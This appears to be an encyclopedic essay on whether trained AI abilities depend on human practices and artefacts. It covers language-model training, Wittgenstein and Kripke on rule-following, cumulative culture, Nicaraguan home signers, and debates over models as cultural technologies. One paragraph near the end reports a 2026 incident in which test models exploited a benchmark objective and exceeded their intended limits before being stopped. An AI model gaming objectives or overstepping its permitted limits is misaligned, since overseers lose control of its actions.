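# Whether trained AI capabilities depend on social practices and human-made artefacts

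## What it means for an ability to depend on other people

A trained AI system gets its abilities from a process that adjusts its weights, a large set of internal numbers, until its outputs improve by some measure. Philosophers and social theorists have argued that human abilities depend on shared customs, tools and inherited knowledge. Whether the abilities of trained systems depend on the same things is a newer question, and the answer varies with what "depend on" means.

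AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that DeepMind described in 2017, learned by playing against itself, given the rules of the game but no records of human play. A language model like those behind today's chatbots can translate a solicitor's letter from Spanish into English, and it learned to do this from an enormous amount of text, mostly written by people. For their training, the language model seems to have depended on other people almost entirely and AlphaGo Zero hardly at all. This comparison doesn't settle what makes a move or a translation good, or what each system needs while it works.

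### Capabilities, and three ways to depend on people

A capability here means what a system can reliably do under stated conditions, as shown by its performance. Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, say that a model can do X just when it would reliably succeed at X if it "tried". Their quotation marks leave open whether a model is an agent. Reliability matters because a program that picked every word at random could, by luck, produce a perfect translation. Even a reliably correct answer can be a coincidence. A chatbot instructed to answer 57 to every question will get "What is 23 + 34?" right without doing the addition. A single failure also proves little. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) defines capability as a stable pattern over groups of similar test items, because one wrong answer may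 come from ambiguous wording or from a fault in the software that extracts the answer.

Dependence in origin means that a system acquired the ability through social practices or artefacts. A social practice is a pattern of activity that people keep up together, with shared standards for doing it correctly. For example, solicitors write to each other and object when a letter is badly drafted. An artefact is anything people have made that others can use, including texts, notations, software, instruments, datasets and the rules of a game. The translator's ability depends on both in its origin. AlphaGo Zero learned by self-play, in which a system produces its own opponents, problems or data for training, but its training also used the rules of Go, which are an artefact.

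An ability is dependent in standard when a human practice fixes what counts as exercising it correctly. Any test of a capability needs what Harding and Sharadin call a success condition, a statement of what it takes to get an item right. For adding two-digit numbers, the condition is that the output equals the sum, though some philosophers would say that even this depends on a practice. For legal translation, people have to supply the condition. In *TransLaw* (2025), human experts scored translations of Hong Kong court judgments for accuracy of legal meaning, coherence and style. These scores were combined using weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, based on specialists' advice, so an extra point for accuracy outweighs an extra point on both of the others together. A different group of lawyers might prefer different weights, which could change which translation scores highest. Go has a much clearer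 success condition, which a computer can check without a human judge, but it too comes from rules that players share. AlphaGo Zero got its skill from self-play, but those rules still determined what counted as a win.

An ability is dependent in use if a system can exercise it only while certain tools, people or institutions are in place. A Go program needs a computer and electricity, but no person has to be present. A translation service may need a client who supplies the letter, a legal glossary, and a lawyer who takes responsibility for the result. How much of this counts as outside help depends on what one includes in the system. Harding and Sharadin identify a language model with its core mathematical function and treat everything else as background conditions, including the software that splits text into pieces. They regard the choice as largely conventional and suggest, as a rule of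 thumb, that whatever stays fixed across all evaluations may count as part of the model. By that rule, if every test of a translation service includes its glossary, the glossary can count as part of the system rather than as outside help.

### Weak and strong claims about origin

The weak claim about origin is the historical claim that this system learned from human material. Researchers can settle it from training records where developers publish them. Records alone do not show which material contributed to a particular ability, since much of a corpus may have contributed nothing to it. To find that out, researchers have to change or remove some of the material, train again and test whether the ability gets worse.

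The strong claim is that no system could have acquired the ability in any other way. One clear counterexample would refute it for that ability. Supporting it is harder, because a system that fails without human material may have failed for some other reason, such as too little computing power or a poor training method. Lupyan, Gentry and Zettersten (2025), in *How important is language for human-like intelligence?*, describe the most direct test of whether language is necessary, which is to train some neural networks on language and others only on nonlinguistic data, then compare them on nonlinguistic versions of the same tasks. They predict, but have not shown, that the networks trained without language would do well at the sorts of things animals do and would struggle with analogy and with working out what others think.

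Testing the strong claim also requires deciding beforehand what counts as human material. If the rules of a game count, AlphaGo Zero is not a counterexample to a claim about Go. If the computer and the training program also count, no AI system could be a counterexample, and the strong claim is true by definition. The word "could" is equally ambiguous, since it may refer to present methods or to any possible method. Experiments provide much more direct evidence about present methods.

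### How a language model is made

Most developers publish little about their training data. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) released every dataset and intermediate version for a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, a US research institute. The largest model has 32 billion weights. Other developers' training recipes differ in detail, but with this one readers can see what human material went in, and when.

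Training starts with a corpus, the text or other data a model learns from. Olmo 3's main corpus held about 5.9 trillion tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Web pages made up 76.1% of it, academic documents 13.6%, program code from the site GitHub 6.9%, and Wikipedia and its sister project Wikibooks 0.04%. The material at this stage is therefore overwhelmingly human writing, and the developers' choices shaped it further. They started with 252.6 billion web documents and removed spam, duplicates and text in languages other than English, which left 9.7 billion. They then repeated some of the best documents up to seven times, judging quality by the score from a classifier, a small program that had learned from examples of text the team regarded as good.

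Pretraining comes next. In this first and largest stage of training, the model learns to predict the next token of the corpus. Lupyan and colleagues give the example of "Good", which "morning" often follows. Suppose, with invented numbers, that only three continuations are possible and that the model scores "morning" at 2, "evening" at 1 and "grief" at 0. The softmax formula turns these scores into probabilities by raising the constant *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each score and dividing each result by their total. The three powers are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, so the probabilities are 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. If the text continues with "morning", the error is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave that word, here 0.41. Training shifts the weights a little so that the score for "morning" rises and the others fall. If the new scores are 2.3, 0.8 and −0.1, the probability of "morning"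 rises to 0.76 and the error drops to 0.27.

The real procedure repeats this across trillions of tokens, with a vocabulary of many thousands. Predicting "Good morning" takes little more than counting, as Lupyan and colleagues point out, but other predictions take more. In English legal letters, "prejudice" often follows "without". To give the phrase its proper probability, a model has to learn when lawyers use it, mainly when they want to negotiate without having an offer held against them in court.

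Pretraining produces a base model, which can continue a text but does not reliably do what a user asks. Given a letter and the instruction "translate this", it may write more of the letter instead. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical account of the later stages of training, calls this "knowledge without behavior". After pretraining, Ettinger and colleagues trained their base model on another 100 billion tokens of selected material. Well over half of these tokens were synthetic, meaning that other models had produced them. Some of the synthetic datasets turn Reddit or Wikipedia material into questions and answers, and so draw indirectly on human writing.

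The standard way to turn a base model into an assistant has three steps, which *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, sets out as follows:

- The model trains on demonstrations, that is, requests paired with good answers.
- The model produces several answers to the same request, people rank them, and a second model (the reward model) learns to predict the ranking.
- Reinforcement learning, which is training by trial that makes high-scoring outputs more likely, adjusts the first model to earn better scores from the reward model, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from its starting point.

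Human judgement enters this procedure directly and on a large scale. *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, 2025) describes tens of thousands of employees who rate model outputs. Human judgement can also enter less directly, as it did with Olmo 3. The requests used to train the version that reasons at length before it answers came partly from real users' conversations with chatbots, but other models wrote most of the answers. Instead of using human rankings, the team paired an answer from a model with 32 billion weights with one from a much weaker related model with 0.6 billion, and trained Olmo to prefer the stronger model's answer. Those models had themselves learned from human text.

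When a task has a definite answer, developers can use a checkable reward instead of a judge of quality. A program compares the output with a known correct answer and scores it. Ettinger and colleagues used roughly 100,000 prompts for this last stage, covering mathematics, coding, instruction following and general chat, with a language model as judge where no program could check the result. The human material at this stage consists of problems, answer keys and checking software. A solicitor's letter has no answer key, which is one reason the experts in *TransLaw* had to read the translations. According to *What Broke & Why*, reinforcement learning can only reshape attempts that a model already makes, though experiments are needed to establish how far this is true.

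A model's weights usually stay fixed after training, but what the system can do still varies with its surroundings. In *Agentic Large Language Models*, van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) use the word "harness" for the code around a model that prepares its prompts, runs its tools and tracks the task's progress. For the letter, the harness might combine the client's text with standing instructions and pass both to the model. If the model's output requests a term lookup, the harness runs the search, adds the result to the prompt and calls the model again, repeating this until the translation is finished. Developers also train models to make such requests, and the training data for Olmo 3 include examples of calling outside functions.

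The user may also paste in two earlier letters with approved translations. The model will often follow their terminology through in-context learning, which means picking up a task from examples in the prompt with no change to the weights. The human material at run time therefore consists of the request, any examples, the glossary and the software that connects them. Farrell and colleagues write that a job applicant who gets a chatbot's help with a cover letter is in a "technically mediated relationship" with thousands of earlier applicants and with the people who rated the model's outputs.

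### "Individual" and "pre-social"

Calling an ability individual can mean that it is located in one person, that she can exercise it alone, or that she acquired it alone. A lawyer who translates a letter alone in a locked room, without a dictionary, has an ability that is individual in the first two senses but not the third, because other people taught her both languages and the law. All three senses also apply to machines. Whether a capability is located in one system depends on the boundary problem that Harding and Sharadin raise, since it may belong to the model, or only to the model together with its harness and glossary. To say that a system can exercise a capability alone is to deny dependence in use. Whoever says that a system acquired a capability alone denies the weak claim about origin, and has to specify how much help "alone" permits, given that people write the training program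 and decide when to stop it.

In one sense, an ability is "pre-social" if it comes before social life in time. For a human being, that would mean before any dealings with others. For a trained system, the natural counterpart is an ability it has before taking in anything from human practices. In a second sense, an ability is pre-social if it can be understood without reference to social life, so that a full account of what the ability is, and of what counts as getting it right, mentions no practice. Calling an ability pre-social in this second sense is close to denying dependence in standard.

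An ability can be pre-social in one of these senses and not in the other. A creature that grew up alone might happen to lay out black and white stones just as a strong Go player would. It would have formed the habit before any social life, but nobody could explain what makes the habit good Go without mentioning the rules that players share. Conversely, a child may learn to float on her back from her mother, but we can explain what floating is using only physics.

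## Why human competence is thought to be social

Most people would accept that humans learn many of their skills from each other. Some philosophers make the stronger claim that nobody could follow a rule, or mean anything by a word, without a shared practice that determines what counts as getting it right. Psychologists and anthropologists have a separate argument about how people acquire their abilities and how little anyone could work out alone.

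### Following a rule

In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Ludwig Wittgenstein describes a pupil who has learned to write out number series and has done exercises up to 1000. When his teacher tells him to keep adding 2 past 1000, he writes 1000, 1004, 1008, 1012. The teacher objects, and the pupil answers that he went on in the same way. Repeating the old examples won't help, because they fit both "add 2" and "add 2 up to 1000, 4 up to 2000, 6 up to 3000". A fuller explanation may not help either, because the pupil could also take that in an unexpected way.

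Saul Kripke turned this puzzle into a sceptical argument in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) sets it out with his numbers. Suppose a woman has never added numbers as large as 57. Kripke invents a function called "quus". If *x* and *y* are both below 57, then *x* quus *y* equals *x* + *y*; otherwise it equals 5. Both functions give 110 for 55 and 55, but for 68 and 57, addition gives 125 and quus gives 5. Every sum she has done fits both functions, so a sceptic asks which one she has meant by "plus" so far. Kripke grants that it is crazy to suggest she meant quus, but it isn't logically impossible, so some fact about her ought to rule it out.

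An obvious candidate is her disposition to answer 125. Kripke has three objections. First, some numbers are too long for her to add in a lifetime, so she has no disposition to answer those sums, and the sceptic can define a new quus that differs from addition only for them. Second, people make systematic mistakes. Someone who always forgets to carry will say that 19 + 19 is 28, because she adds 9 and 9, writes down the 8 and loses the ten. If her dispositions fixed what she meant, 28 would be the right answer by her own rule. Third, her dispositions concern what she will say, not what she should say if she means addition.

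Kripke's argument for bringing in other people then goes like this:

1. Someone who means addition by "plus" can give right or wrong answers to sums she has never done.
2. No fact about her considered alone, including her past answers, her dispositions and the images or instructions in her mind, separates the right answers from the wrong ones.
3. Other people can compare her answers with their own, and treat her as an adder if she agrees with them often enough.
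4. So talk of her meaning addition makes sense only when we consider her as a member of a community.

The conclusion is a claim of dependence in standard, and it leaves open where she learned to add. Kripke describes when people are justified in saying "she means addition" and why saying it is useful, for example to a shopper who wants five apples and needs a grocer who counts as she does. He doesn't claim to have found the missing fact. A whole community, like one person, has done only a finite number of sums, so a sceptic could ask whether everyone has meant quus all along. Agreement gives people a reason to trust each other's arithmetic, but it's much less clear that it could make 125 the correct answer.

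David Lewis, another American philosopher, rejected the second premise. On his view, someone who adds large numbers is going on in the same way as before, while someone who follows quus has to do something different after a certain point. The woman does not intend to do anything different, so she means addition. If this is right, she can mean addition without anyone else's help. Lewis relies on the idea that some properties are more "natural" than others. Paul Boghossian objects that a notion designed for physical properties such as electric charge does not obviously apply to mathematical functions.

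Wittgenstein himself thought that the puzzle came from a misunderstanding. If understanding a rule always meant interpreting it, one would need a further rule for interpreting the first, and so on without end. Trained people mostly just act, as when a walker turns where a signpost points without deciding how to read it. Wittgenstein adds that she is going by the signpost only because there is an established custom of using signposts. He concludes that following a rule is a practice and that nobody can follow one "privately", since thinking that one was following it would then be the same as following it. The argument assumes that a person who follows a rule must be capable of getting it wrong while believing she has it right, and that only an established practice makes this possible. Philosophers have disagreed for seventy years about whether one person can have such a practice.

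### Alone from birth

Wittgenstein illustrates the problem of privacy with a diary. A man writes "S" on each day that he has a certain sensation, which he cannot define for anyone. When he writes "S" again, he cannot tell whether he is using the sign correctly or only seems to himself to be. "S" therefore has no standard of correctness and isn't a word.

In 1954, the philosophers A. J. Ayer and Rush Rhees debated whether a Robinson Crusoe who had grown up alone could invent a language. *Discussions of a Private Language* (Munz, 2024) quotes their exchange and Rhees's unpublished notes. Ayer saw no contradiction in supposing that such a person invented names for things on his island. Crusoe would be justified in using a name, Ayer thought, because he could see the features it described. Rhees replied that this assumed what Ayer had to prove. He argued that Crusoe could name a thing only if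 it were possible for him to follow his own definition incorrectly. Rhees could not see what following it incorrectly would mean if each new use might as well be a new definition. He held that a language must be spoken by many people.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Private Language* defends an intermediate reading, on which a language has to be one that other people could share, even if nobody ever does. The diarist's sign refers only to something inside him, but Crusoe lives in a world that doesn't depend on his impressions of it. Suppose he cuts a notch in a stick for every bird in his trap. If he cuts four notches and later finds three birds, he can discover his mistake without help. Wittgenstein also imagines people who speak only in monologue, whose language a visiting explorer might learn to translate, though he does not say how they learned to speak. The entry compares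 language to chess, which is essentially a game for two, although a person can play against herself.

Crusoe's recount reveals an error only if his notches stand for a number of birds, and a supporter of Rhees can still ask what makes them do so. Claudine Verheggen, who draws on the philosopher Donald Davidson, argues that a person can grasp the possibility of being mistaken only by talking with someone else about things they can both observe. If she is right, a Crusoe who had always been alone could not follow rules, but one companion would be enough. If Ayer is right, rule-following requires regular behaviour and a world to check it against, and only some rules, such as those of chess, depend on a community's standards.

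Noam Chomsky goes further than Ayer in *Knowledge of Language* (1986), where he treats a language as a state of one person's mind and brain, which he calls an I-language. A child who says "sleeped" is following a rule for the past tense even though the adults around her follow a different one, and a linguist can work out her rule from what she says. "English" is then a loose name for many individual states that are similar enough for people to understand each other. When the sceptic asks what makes it true that she has one rule and not another, Chomsky answers that it's a fact about her mind, which our best theory of that mind identifies. Such a theory goes beyond the evidence, as any scientific theory does.

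Kripke would say that Chomsky's account describes only what a speaker does and leaves out what she ought to do. Chomsky can answer that a slip of the tongue departs from the speaker's own grammar, so she can make mistakes by her own standard. His view denies that this standard depends on other people, but allows that the origin of her competence partly does, since a child has to hear speech to end up with English rather than Japanese. The view works best for grammar, because in law or medicine speakers often accept that other people know better than they do what their words mean.

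### Making a claim

Robert Brandom makes the possibility of such challenges central to his theory of language. In *Making It Explicit* (1994), he compares a person who reports that something is red with a parrot trained to squawk "That's red" at red things. The parrot may be just as reliable, but it doesn't conclude that the thing is coloured, or take back its squawk on learning that the thing is green, so Brandom denies that it has made a claim.

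According to Brandom, to assert something is to take on a commitment. Suppose a tenant writes to her landlord, "I paid the rent on 1 March". She is committed to whatever follows from this, including that she paid before April, and she can't consistently add that she has paid nothing all year. The landlord may ask for proof. If she sends a bank statement, she shows that she is entitled to her claim, and he can repeat it to his accountant and refer any questions to her. Each of them keeps track of what the others are committed and entitled to, which Brandom calls scorekeeping.

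Brandom holds that making a claim involves commitments, and that commitments exist only where people treat each other as having them. He concludes that there can be no claims without a social practice. He extends this to thought, because he holds that a belief gets its content from the same network of reasons as a claim does. If he is right, the standards for judging all claims and beliefs depend on social practice. But each person keeps track of commitments from her own point of view, and Brandom allows that a whole community can be wrong about what follows from a claim, so the majority doesn't decide what is correct.

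Critics can question whether commitments need other people. The tenant might leave herself a note saying that the back door is locked, then find the door open and cross the note out. She would seem to be holding herself to what she wrote. Brandom could reply that if she alone decides what the note committed her to, she can never really fall short of it, which is the same question that Crusoe's case raises. Infants and animals are also a difficulty, since a dog seems to have beliefs about where its food is without making claims to anyone.

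### Words that other people understand better

Hilary Putnam admitted in "The Meaning of 'Meaning'" (1975) that he couldn't tell an elm from a beech. His word "elm" still referred to elms and not to beeches. Putnam explained that he relied on other speakers who could tell the trees apart, an arrangement he called the division of linguistic labour.

Tyler Burge applied the idea to beliefs in "Individualism and the Mental" (1979). He describes a man who has had arthritis for years and believes many true things about it. The man tells his doctor that it has spread to his thigh. The doctor explains that arthritis affects only joints, so the man's belief was false. Burge then imagines the same man, with the same bodily history and experiences, in a community where people also use "arthritis" for ailments like the one in his thigh. His statement to the doctor would be true in that community.

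Burge argues that the man believes something false in the first community and something true in the second. If the medical facts are the same, these must be different beliefs. But nothing about the man himself differs between the two cases, so what he believes depends partly on how other people use a word. Philosophers call this content externalism. Putnam also had a version that involves no other people. On an imaginary planet where the liquid in the rivers is chemically different from our water, the inhabitants' word "water" would refer to that liquid.

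Some philosophers reply that the man was mistaken about the word and never had a false belief about the disease. Burge points out that patients who are corrected usually accept that they were wrong about arthritis and ask what is the matter with their leg.

Another reply is that Burge's example is right but some mental content is still fixed inside the head. In both communities the man rubs the same thigh and visits a doctor for apparently the same reason, and a psychologist would like one explanation to cover both cases. In *Psychosemantics* (1987), Jerry Fodor proposed that the man has "narrow content", a function from contexts to ordinary contents. In our community, the function gives the belief that he has arthritis in his thigh, and in the other it gives the belief that he has the wider ailment there. The function is the same in both cases because his internal state is the same. Narrow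 content is hard to state on its own, because any words used to state it already have ordinary meanings. But if it exists, only part of what people think depends on a community for its standard. Burge's example also works because the man defers to experts, and he would not need to defer to them about whether his leg hurts.

### Learning from other people

The Soviet psychologist Lev Vygotsky argued that children depend on other people to acquire skills, which is a further claim than that a community sets the standard for them. In work from the 1920s and 1930s, partly published in English as *Mind in Society* (1978), he held that every higher mental function appears twice, first between people and then within the child. For example, a baby reaches for a toy and fails to get it, and her mother sees this and hands it to her. Eventually the baby makes the movement to signal to her mother, and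 the failed grasp becomes pointing.

Vygotsky also argued that tests of what children can do alone miss part of their ability. He imagined two ten-year-olds who, working alone, both solve problems at the level of an average eight-year-old. With help from an adult, one can solve problems meant for twelve-year-olds and the other only those meant for nine-year-olds. He called the gap between unaided and aided performance the zone of proximal development, which is four years for the first child and one for the second.

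Vygotsky argues that abilities such as deliberate attention and reasoning have a social origin because they begin in joint activity, and children then learn to do alone what they first did with others. This order of events supports only the weak claim about origin, not the stronger claim that children could not develop these abilities without help. Help makes most tasks easier, so we would expect children to succeed with help first even at something they could eventually have managed alone.

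Karl Marx had made a stronger claim in his 1857 draft introduction to the *Grundrisse*, where he called production by an isolated individual outside society as absurd as the development of language without people who live together and talk to each other. He was criticising economists such as Adam Smith and David Ricardo, who began their theories with a lone hunter or fisherman. As *History, Production and Method in the ‘1857 Introduction’* explains, Marx thought that this isolated individual did not exist before capitalism and that these economists had mistaken a recent condition for a permanent one.

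Marx made an exception for a civilised person stranded in the wilderness, who can work alone because he brings with him what society has given him. Marx is therefore claiming that people acquire productive ability through society, though they can sometimes use it alone. His argument assumes that nobody could acquire the relevant skills alone, and the comparison with language only illustrates this assumption. There is now some evidence on whether people could develop a language without a community.

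### Cumulative culture

Anthropologists and psychologists have since explained in more detail why people need each other to become competent. Michael Tomasello, in *The Cultural Origins of Human Cognition* (1999), describes a ratchet, in which people copy each other accurately enough that improvements survive and the next generation starts from them. Joseph Henrich, in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015), adds that people often copy techniques without knowing why they work. One of his examples is the Burke and Wills expedition, whose leaders died in the Australian interior in 1861. They had been eating nardoo, a fern that local Aboriginal people prepared in several steps to make it safe. Henrich argues that the explorers left out some of these steps and poisoned themselves while eating large amounts of it.

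The argument is that many human techniques contain more improvements than one person could discover in a lifetime, and that people learn those improvements by copying others and being taught. So a person living alone could not have acquired these techniques. This conclusion is the strong claim about origin, restricted to one person in one lifetime.

In *Identification of the Social and Cognitive Processes Underlying Human Cumulative Culture* (2012), Dean, Kendal and colleagues looked for the behaviour that makes this accumulation possible. They gave groups of chimpanzees, capuchin monkeys, and three- and four-year-old children a puzzle box with three stages, each building on the last and giving a better reward. Sliding a door uncovered the first reward, pressing a button let the door slide further to the second, and turning a dial let it slide further still to the third. The rewards were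 food for the animals and stickers for the children.

After 30 hours with the box, one of 33 chimpanzees had reached the third stage and four others had reached the second. After 53 hours, two capuchins had reached the second stage and none had reached the third. The children had only two and a half hours, but in five of their eight groups at least two children reached the third stage. Dean and colleagues saw children teach each other with spoken instructions, imitate each other and share their stickers, none of which they saw in the chimpanzees or capuchins. Children who did or received more of this tended to be more successful.

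This is a correlation, and the species differ in many other ways. In Discover's *Why humans stand on giant shoulders, but chimps and monkeys don't*, the primatologist Victoria Horner cautioned that the results don't show that chimpanzees have no cumulative culture. More seriously, the original study never tested whether a child could open the box alone. Reindl, Gwilliams and colleagues tested this in *Skills and motivations underlying children's cumulative cultural learning* (2020) and found that children could reach the final stage without social support. They argue that the box fits a process-based definition of cumulative culture, in which people build on earlier steps, but not a product-based one, in which people achieve what no individual could alone. The experiment therefore supports the view that children learn a great deal from each other, but not the strong claim about origin. Cases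 like nardoo fit that claim better, although they have no control group.

### Children who invent signs

Some deaf children cannot hear enough to learn to speak and grow up in hearing families where nobody signs. Many of them invent gestures to communicate with their relatives, which researchers call home sign. Unlike a Crusoe, these children live with people who respond to them, but they have no existing language to learn from.

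*From iconic handshapes to grammatical contrasts* follows one of them, a Nicaraguan boy whom the researchers call Julio, from age seven to twelve. He rarely attended school, and his family did not sign. In many sign languages, a signer can shape her hand as if holding a book to show that somebody moved it, or make her hand represent the book to show that it fell. Julio came to use these two types of handshape differently for events with and without somebody acting, though not in quite the same pattern as adult signers. Nobody had taught him to. This is the kind of evidence that would support Chomsky's view, since it suggests that individuals bring some linguistic structure with them.

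Home sign also lacks some features of established languages. English speakers describe a ball rolling down a hill with separate words for the manner of movement ("rolls") and its path ("down"). *Simultaneous structures in sign languages* reports that Turkish home signers merged manner and path into a single gesture for roughly half of such events and showed only the path for about another 35%. Children who learn an established sign language commonly use separate signs for the two, one after the other.

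Nicaraguan Sign Language developed after home signers came together at school. Before the 1970s, deaf people in Nicaragua had little contact with each other. A school in Managua opened in 1974 with 25 deaf pupils and had 251 by 1983, according to *The organization of verb meaning in Lengua de Señas Nicaragüense (LSN)*. *Community interactions and phonemic inventories in emerging sign languages* puts the number above 400, apparently including a vocational school. The teachers concentrated on lip-reading in Spanish, but the children were free to sign outside the classroom. *Birth of a Language in the Backlands of Brazil* describes how they converged on shared signs on the school bus and in the playground.

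Later signers changed the language the first pupils had created. If a signer acts out walking and then eating, a viewer may not know whether the same man did both. The signer can make this clear by naming each man, or by assigning each man a location in the space in front of her and using it consistently. *Referential shift in Nicaraguan Sign Language* traces a shift from naming to using locations as the language developed.

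Marx was therefore partly right about language. The Nicaraguan children needed no earlier language to copy, but they developed a full one only after they began to live and talk together. A community may also affect abilities that don't look linguistic. *Visible Social Interactions Do Not Support the Development of False Belief Understanding* compares adult home signers with the first pupils at the Managua school. Neither group had an established sign language to learn from, but the pupils could sign with each other, whereas a home signer's relatives use the gestures only with him. The home signers had watched people deal with one another all their lives, yet they did poorly on tests of whether they understood that someone can believe something untrue, such as that her keys are still where she left them. The pupils did better, but they had also had schooling that most home signers lack, so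 language may not explain the whole difference.

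## Whether these arguments carry over to trained systems

Wittgenstein, Marx and Vygotsky wrote about people, and some arguments in their tradition depend on facts about people. The argument from cumulative culture, for example, depends on how little one person can discover in a lifetime, but a program can play more games of Go in a few days than a person could in eighty years. Arguments about what makes a claim correct, or what a word refers to, are more general, because they don't depend on the speaker's lifespan or what her brain is made of. Writers who have applied these ideas to language models disagree about whether a model is like a speaker at all or more like a book.

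### A technology for passing on culture

Farrell and colleagues think the debate over whether large models are intelligent agents is misconceived. They class the models with writing, print, markets and bureaucracies, all of which let people use information that others have accumulated. In *AI as Social Technology*, Farrell and Shalizi call it a category error to think of a model as an agent in the making.

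Farrell and colleagues rely heavily on a comparison with markets. The economist Friedrich Hayek argued that a price summarises a mass of facts that nobody could survey. A baker who sees the price of flour rise knows to use less of it, even if she has never heard of the drought or new tax that raised it. The price is useful because it leaves out nearly all of these facts, which is also why she can't work out the cause from the price alone. Farrell and colleagues describe a language model as a similar summary, made from text. Unlike with a library catalogue, people can also use it to transform the material, for example by turning an ornate letter into a plain one.

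Summaries can also favour some people over others. Farrell and Shalizi give the example of nineteenth-century Chicago, where traders sorted grain into grades so that buyers didn't have to inspect every load. The owners of the grain elevators bought from farmers and mixed good grain with worse until the mixture just qualified for a more profitable grade. The farmers felt cheated but found it hard to explain how, because the grading looked like a technical matter. Farrell and Shalizi expect similar quarrels over AI, because what a model loses when it summarises human writing may matter much more to some people than to others.

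Farrell and Shalizi write that a model creates social relations between its users and the people who wrote its training text. On this view, someone who uses a chatbot is dealing with other people without seeing them. Farrell and Shalizi also write that anyone with access to both the model and the corpus can trace connections from an output to particular sources. This makes the claim about where outputs come from unusually concrete, although few outsiders have that access.

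Farrell and colleagues make the separate claim that models are not agents. They argue that intelligent agents perceive and act on a changing world, build models of it, revise them as evidence comes in, and set themselves new goals, whereas cultural technologies can only spread the results of this work. One of the four, the psychologist Alison Gopnik, had earlier tested for this difference with Eunice Yiu and Eliza Kosoy. *Transmission Versus Truth, Imitation Versus Innovation* describes their experiment, which asked children, adults and several language models to choose objects for unfamiliar uses. For example, the task might be to draw a circle without a compass, using a ruler, a stove or a teapot with a round base. People usually associate the ruler with a compass, but the teapot is more useful here. Children and adults chose the useful object more reliably than the models did. However,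 the models dated from the first year or so of ChatGPT, so the result is weak evidence about what later models can do, and weaker still about what any model could do.

One objection to the view that a trained model is a kind of library is that people also rely on what they inherit. They learn language, arithmetic and manners from others, and this does not make them libraries. Models have also produced new mathematics, which libraries do not do.

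The market comparison suggests an answer to the point about mathematics. A market isn't an agent, yet it produces prices that nobody knew beforehand, so a model might also produce a new proof without being an agent. But anyone who gives this answer can no longer put much weight on the teapot example, because if non-agents can find new things, a system's failure to do so doesn't show that it isn't an agent.

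The remaining argument concerns the list of things that agents do. Farrell and colleagues see no reason in principle why an artificial system couldn't do them, given that brains can, but in 2025 they thought that all existing systems were a long way off. A language model by itself neither perceives nor acts. The same model inside a harness can run a program, take in the error message and try something else, which is closer to acting on the world and revising a plan. Whether that is close enough depends partly on whether the harness counts as part of the system. A system may also be both an agent and a cultural technology. A company is a social technology if a bureaucracy is, and people hold companies responsible for what they do. The argument that models are a cultural technology is a strong account of where their abilities came from, but a much weaker account of what they can't do.

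### Commitments and consequences

Other critics argue that models have no part in the practices that give words their meaning. In *Large Models of What?*, Birhane and McGann (2024) draw on enactive cognitive science, which explains thinking through the activity of living bodies that must sustain themselves. They treat language as something people do together, which they call "languaging".

Some who distinguish a child's learning from a model's concede that both learn from language that is public, shared and historical, and that Wittgenstein's argument against a private language therefore gives no direct reason to exclude the model. They argue that the child differs because she takes part in conversation while she learns. She changes the conversation at the breakfast table, whereas a corpus is a fixed record of what other people once wrote.

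Birhane and McGann say that human language has three features that models lack. The first is embodiment. When words fail, two people can point at something or try it together to find out whether they mean the same thing. The second is participation, meaning that speakers constantly help each other communicate. Birhane and McGann cite a study which found that people in ordinary conversation ask for clarification every 84 seconds on average. The third is precarity, meaning that a speaker, unlike ChatGPT, always has something at stake. She may offend her sister or lose a job, and she talks partly to manage such risks.

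Birhane and McGann's main example is "algospeak". Some social media platforms automatically filter posts on subjects such as death and sex, so users have begun to write "unalive" for "dead" and "accountants" for "sex workers". Birhane and McGann argue that this happens only because people badly want to keep talking about a subject and their community shares enough experience to guess what the new word means. A model can pick up a new word from its prompt, but they doubt that it would coin one to say something that a filter was blocking.

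Parts of this argument are observations about the chatbots of 2023 and 2024, such as the complaint that they hardly ever ask for clarification. That complaint no longer applies once developers train a model to ask questions. Better models could also undermine the argument that the sociologist Harry Collins made in *Artifictional Intelligence* (2018). He argued that fluency comes from living among the people who speak a language, so people will be able to tell a computer that nobody has socialised from a fluent speaker. This becomes harder to defend as performance improves. The argument about stakes doesn't depend on performance in this way, because a model that asked for clarification every 84 seconds would still have nothing at stake.

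Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, builds a whole account on this second kind of argument and makes it independent of performance. He combines Wittgenstein and Brandom with the sociologist Niklas Luhmann, for whom communication is complete when somebody understands an utterance, whatever the sender had in mind. A model's output can therefore be part of communication. But people do everything that makes it correct or incorrect, and Fenoglio gives three conditions that define this asymmetry:

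- People alone decide whether an output is correct.
- People alone are accountable for what follows from it.
- An output has no standing until somebody takes it up, even if only to reject it.

Suppose a model translates the solicitor's letter and changes a 13-day deadline to 30 days, so the client misses it. A lawyer compares the two texts and finds the mistake. The client loses his case and the firm compensates him, but nothing happens to the model. If nobody had read the translation, it would have been neither good nor bad in Fenoglio's sense. He insists that a better model would change none of this and would only make people more likely to forget it. In 2022, *Norm Participation Grounds Language* had used a similar argument to conclude that, because a system cannot "suffer the consequences", the organisation that deploys it must take on the commitments its outputs seem to make.

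Fenoglio applies his account to an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI models under test reached a narrow benchmark objective through a series of unforeseen exploits, exceeding their intended limits before anyone stopped them. He says the people in charge temporarily lost control but remained accountable, because they had set the objective and the permissions and had to answer for the breach. He seems right about accountability. His view also implies that a system can do a great deal without supervision and still have no standing in his sense.

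Defenders of the models can point out that human raters mark down bad answers during training, which one might call a sanction. In a 2023 paper, Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière go further, arguing that human raters pass on a standard aimed at truth and that this standard connects a model's words to the world. Lederman and Mahowald (2024) summarise their argument in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*.

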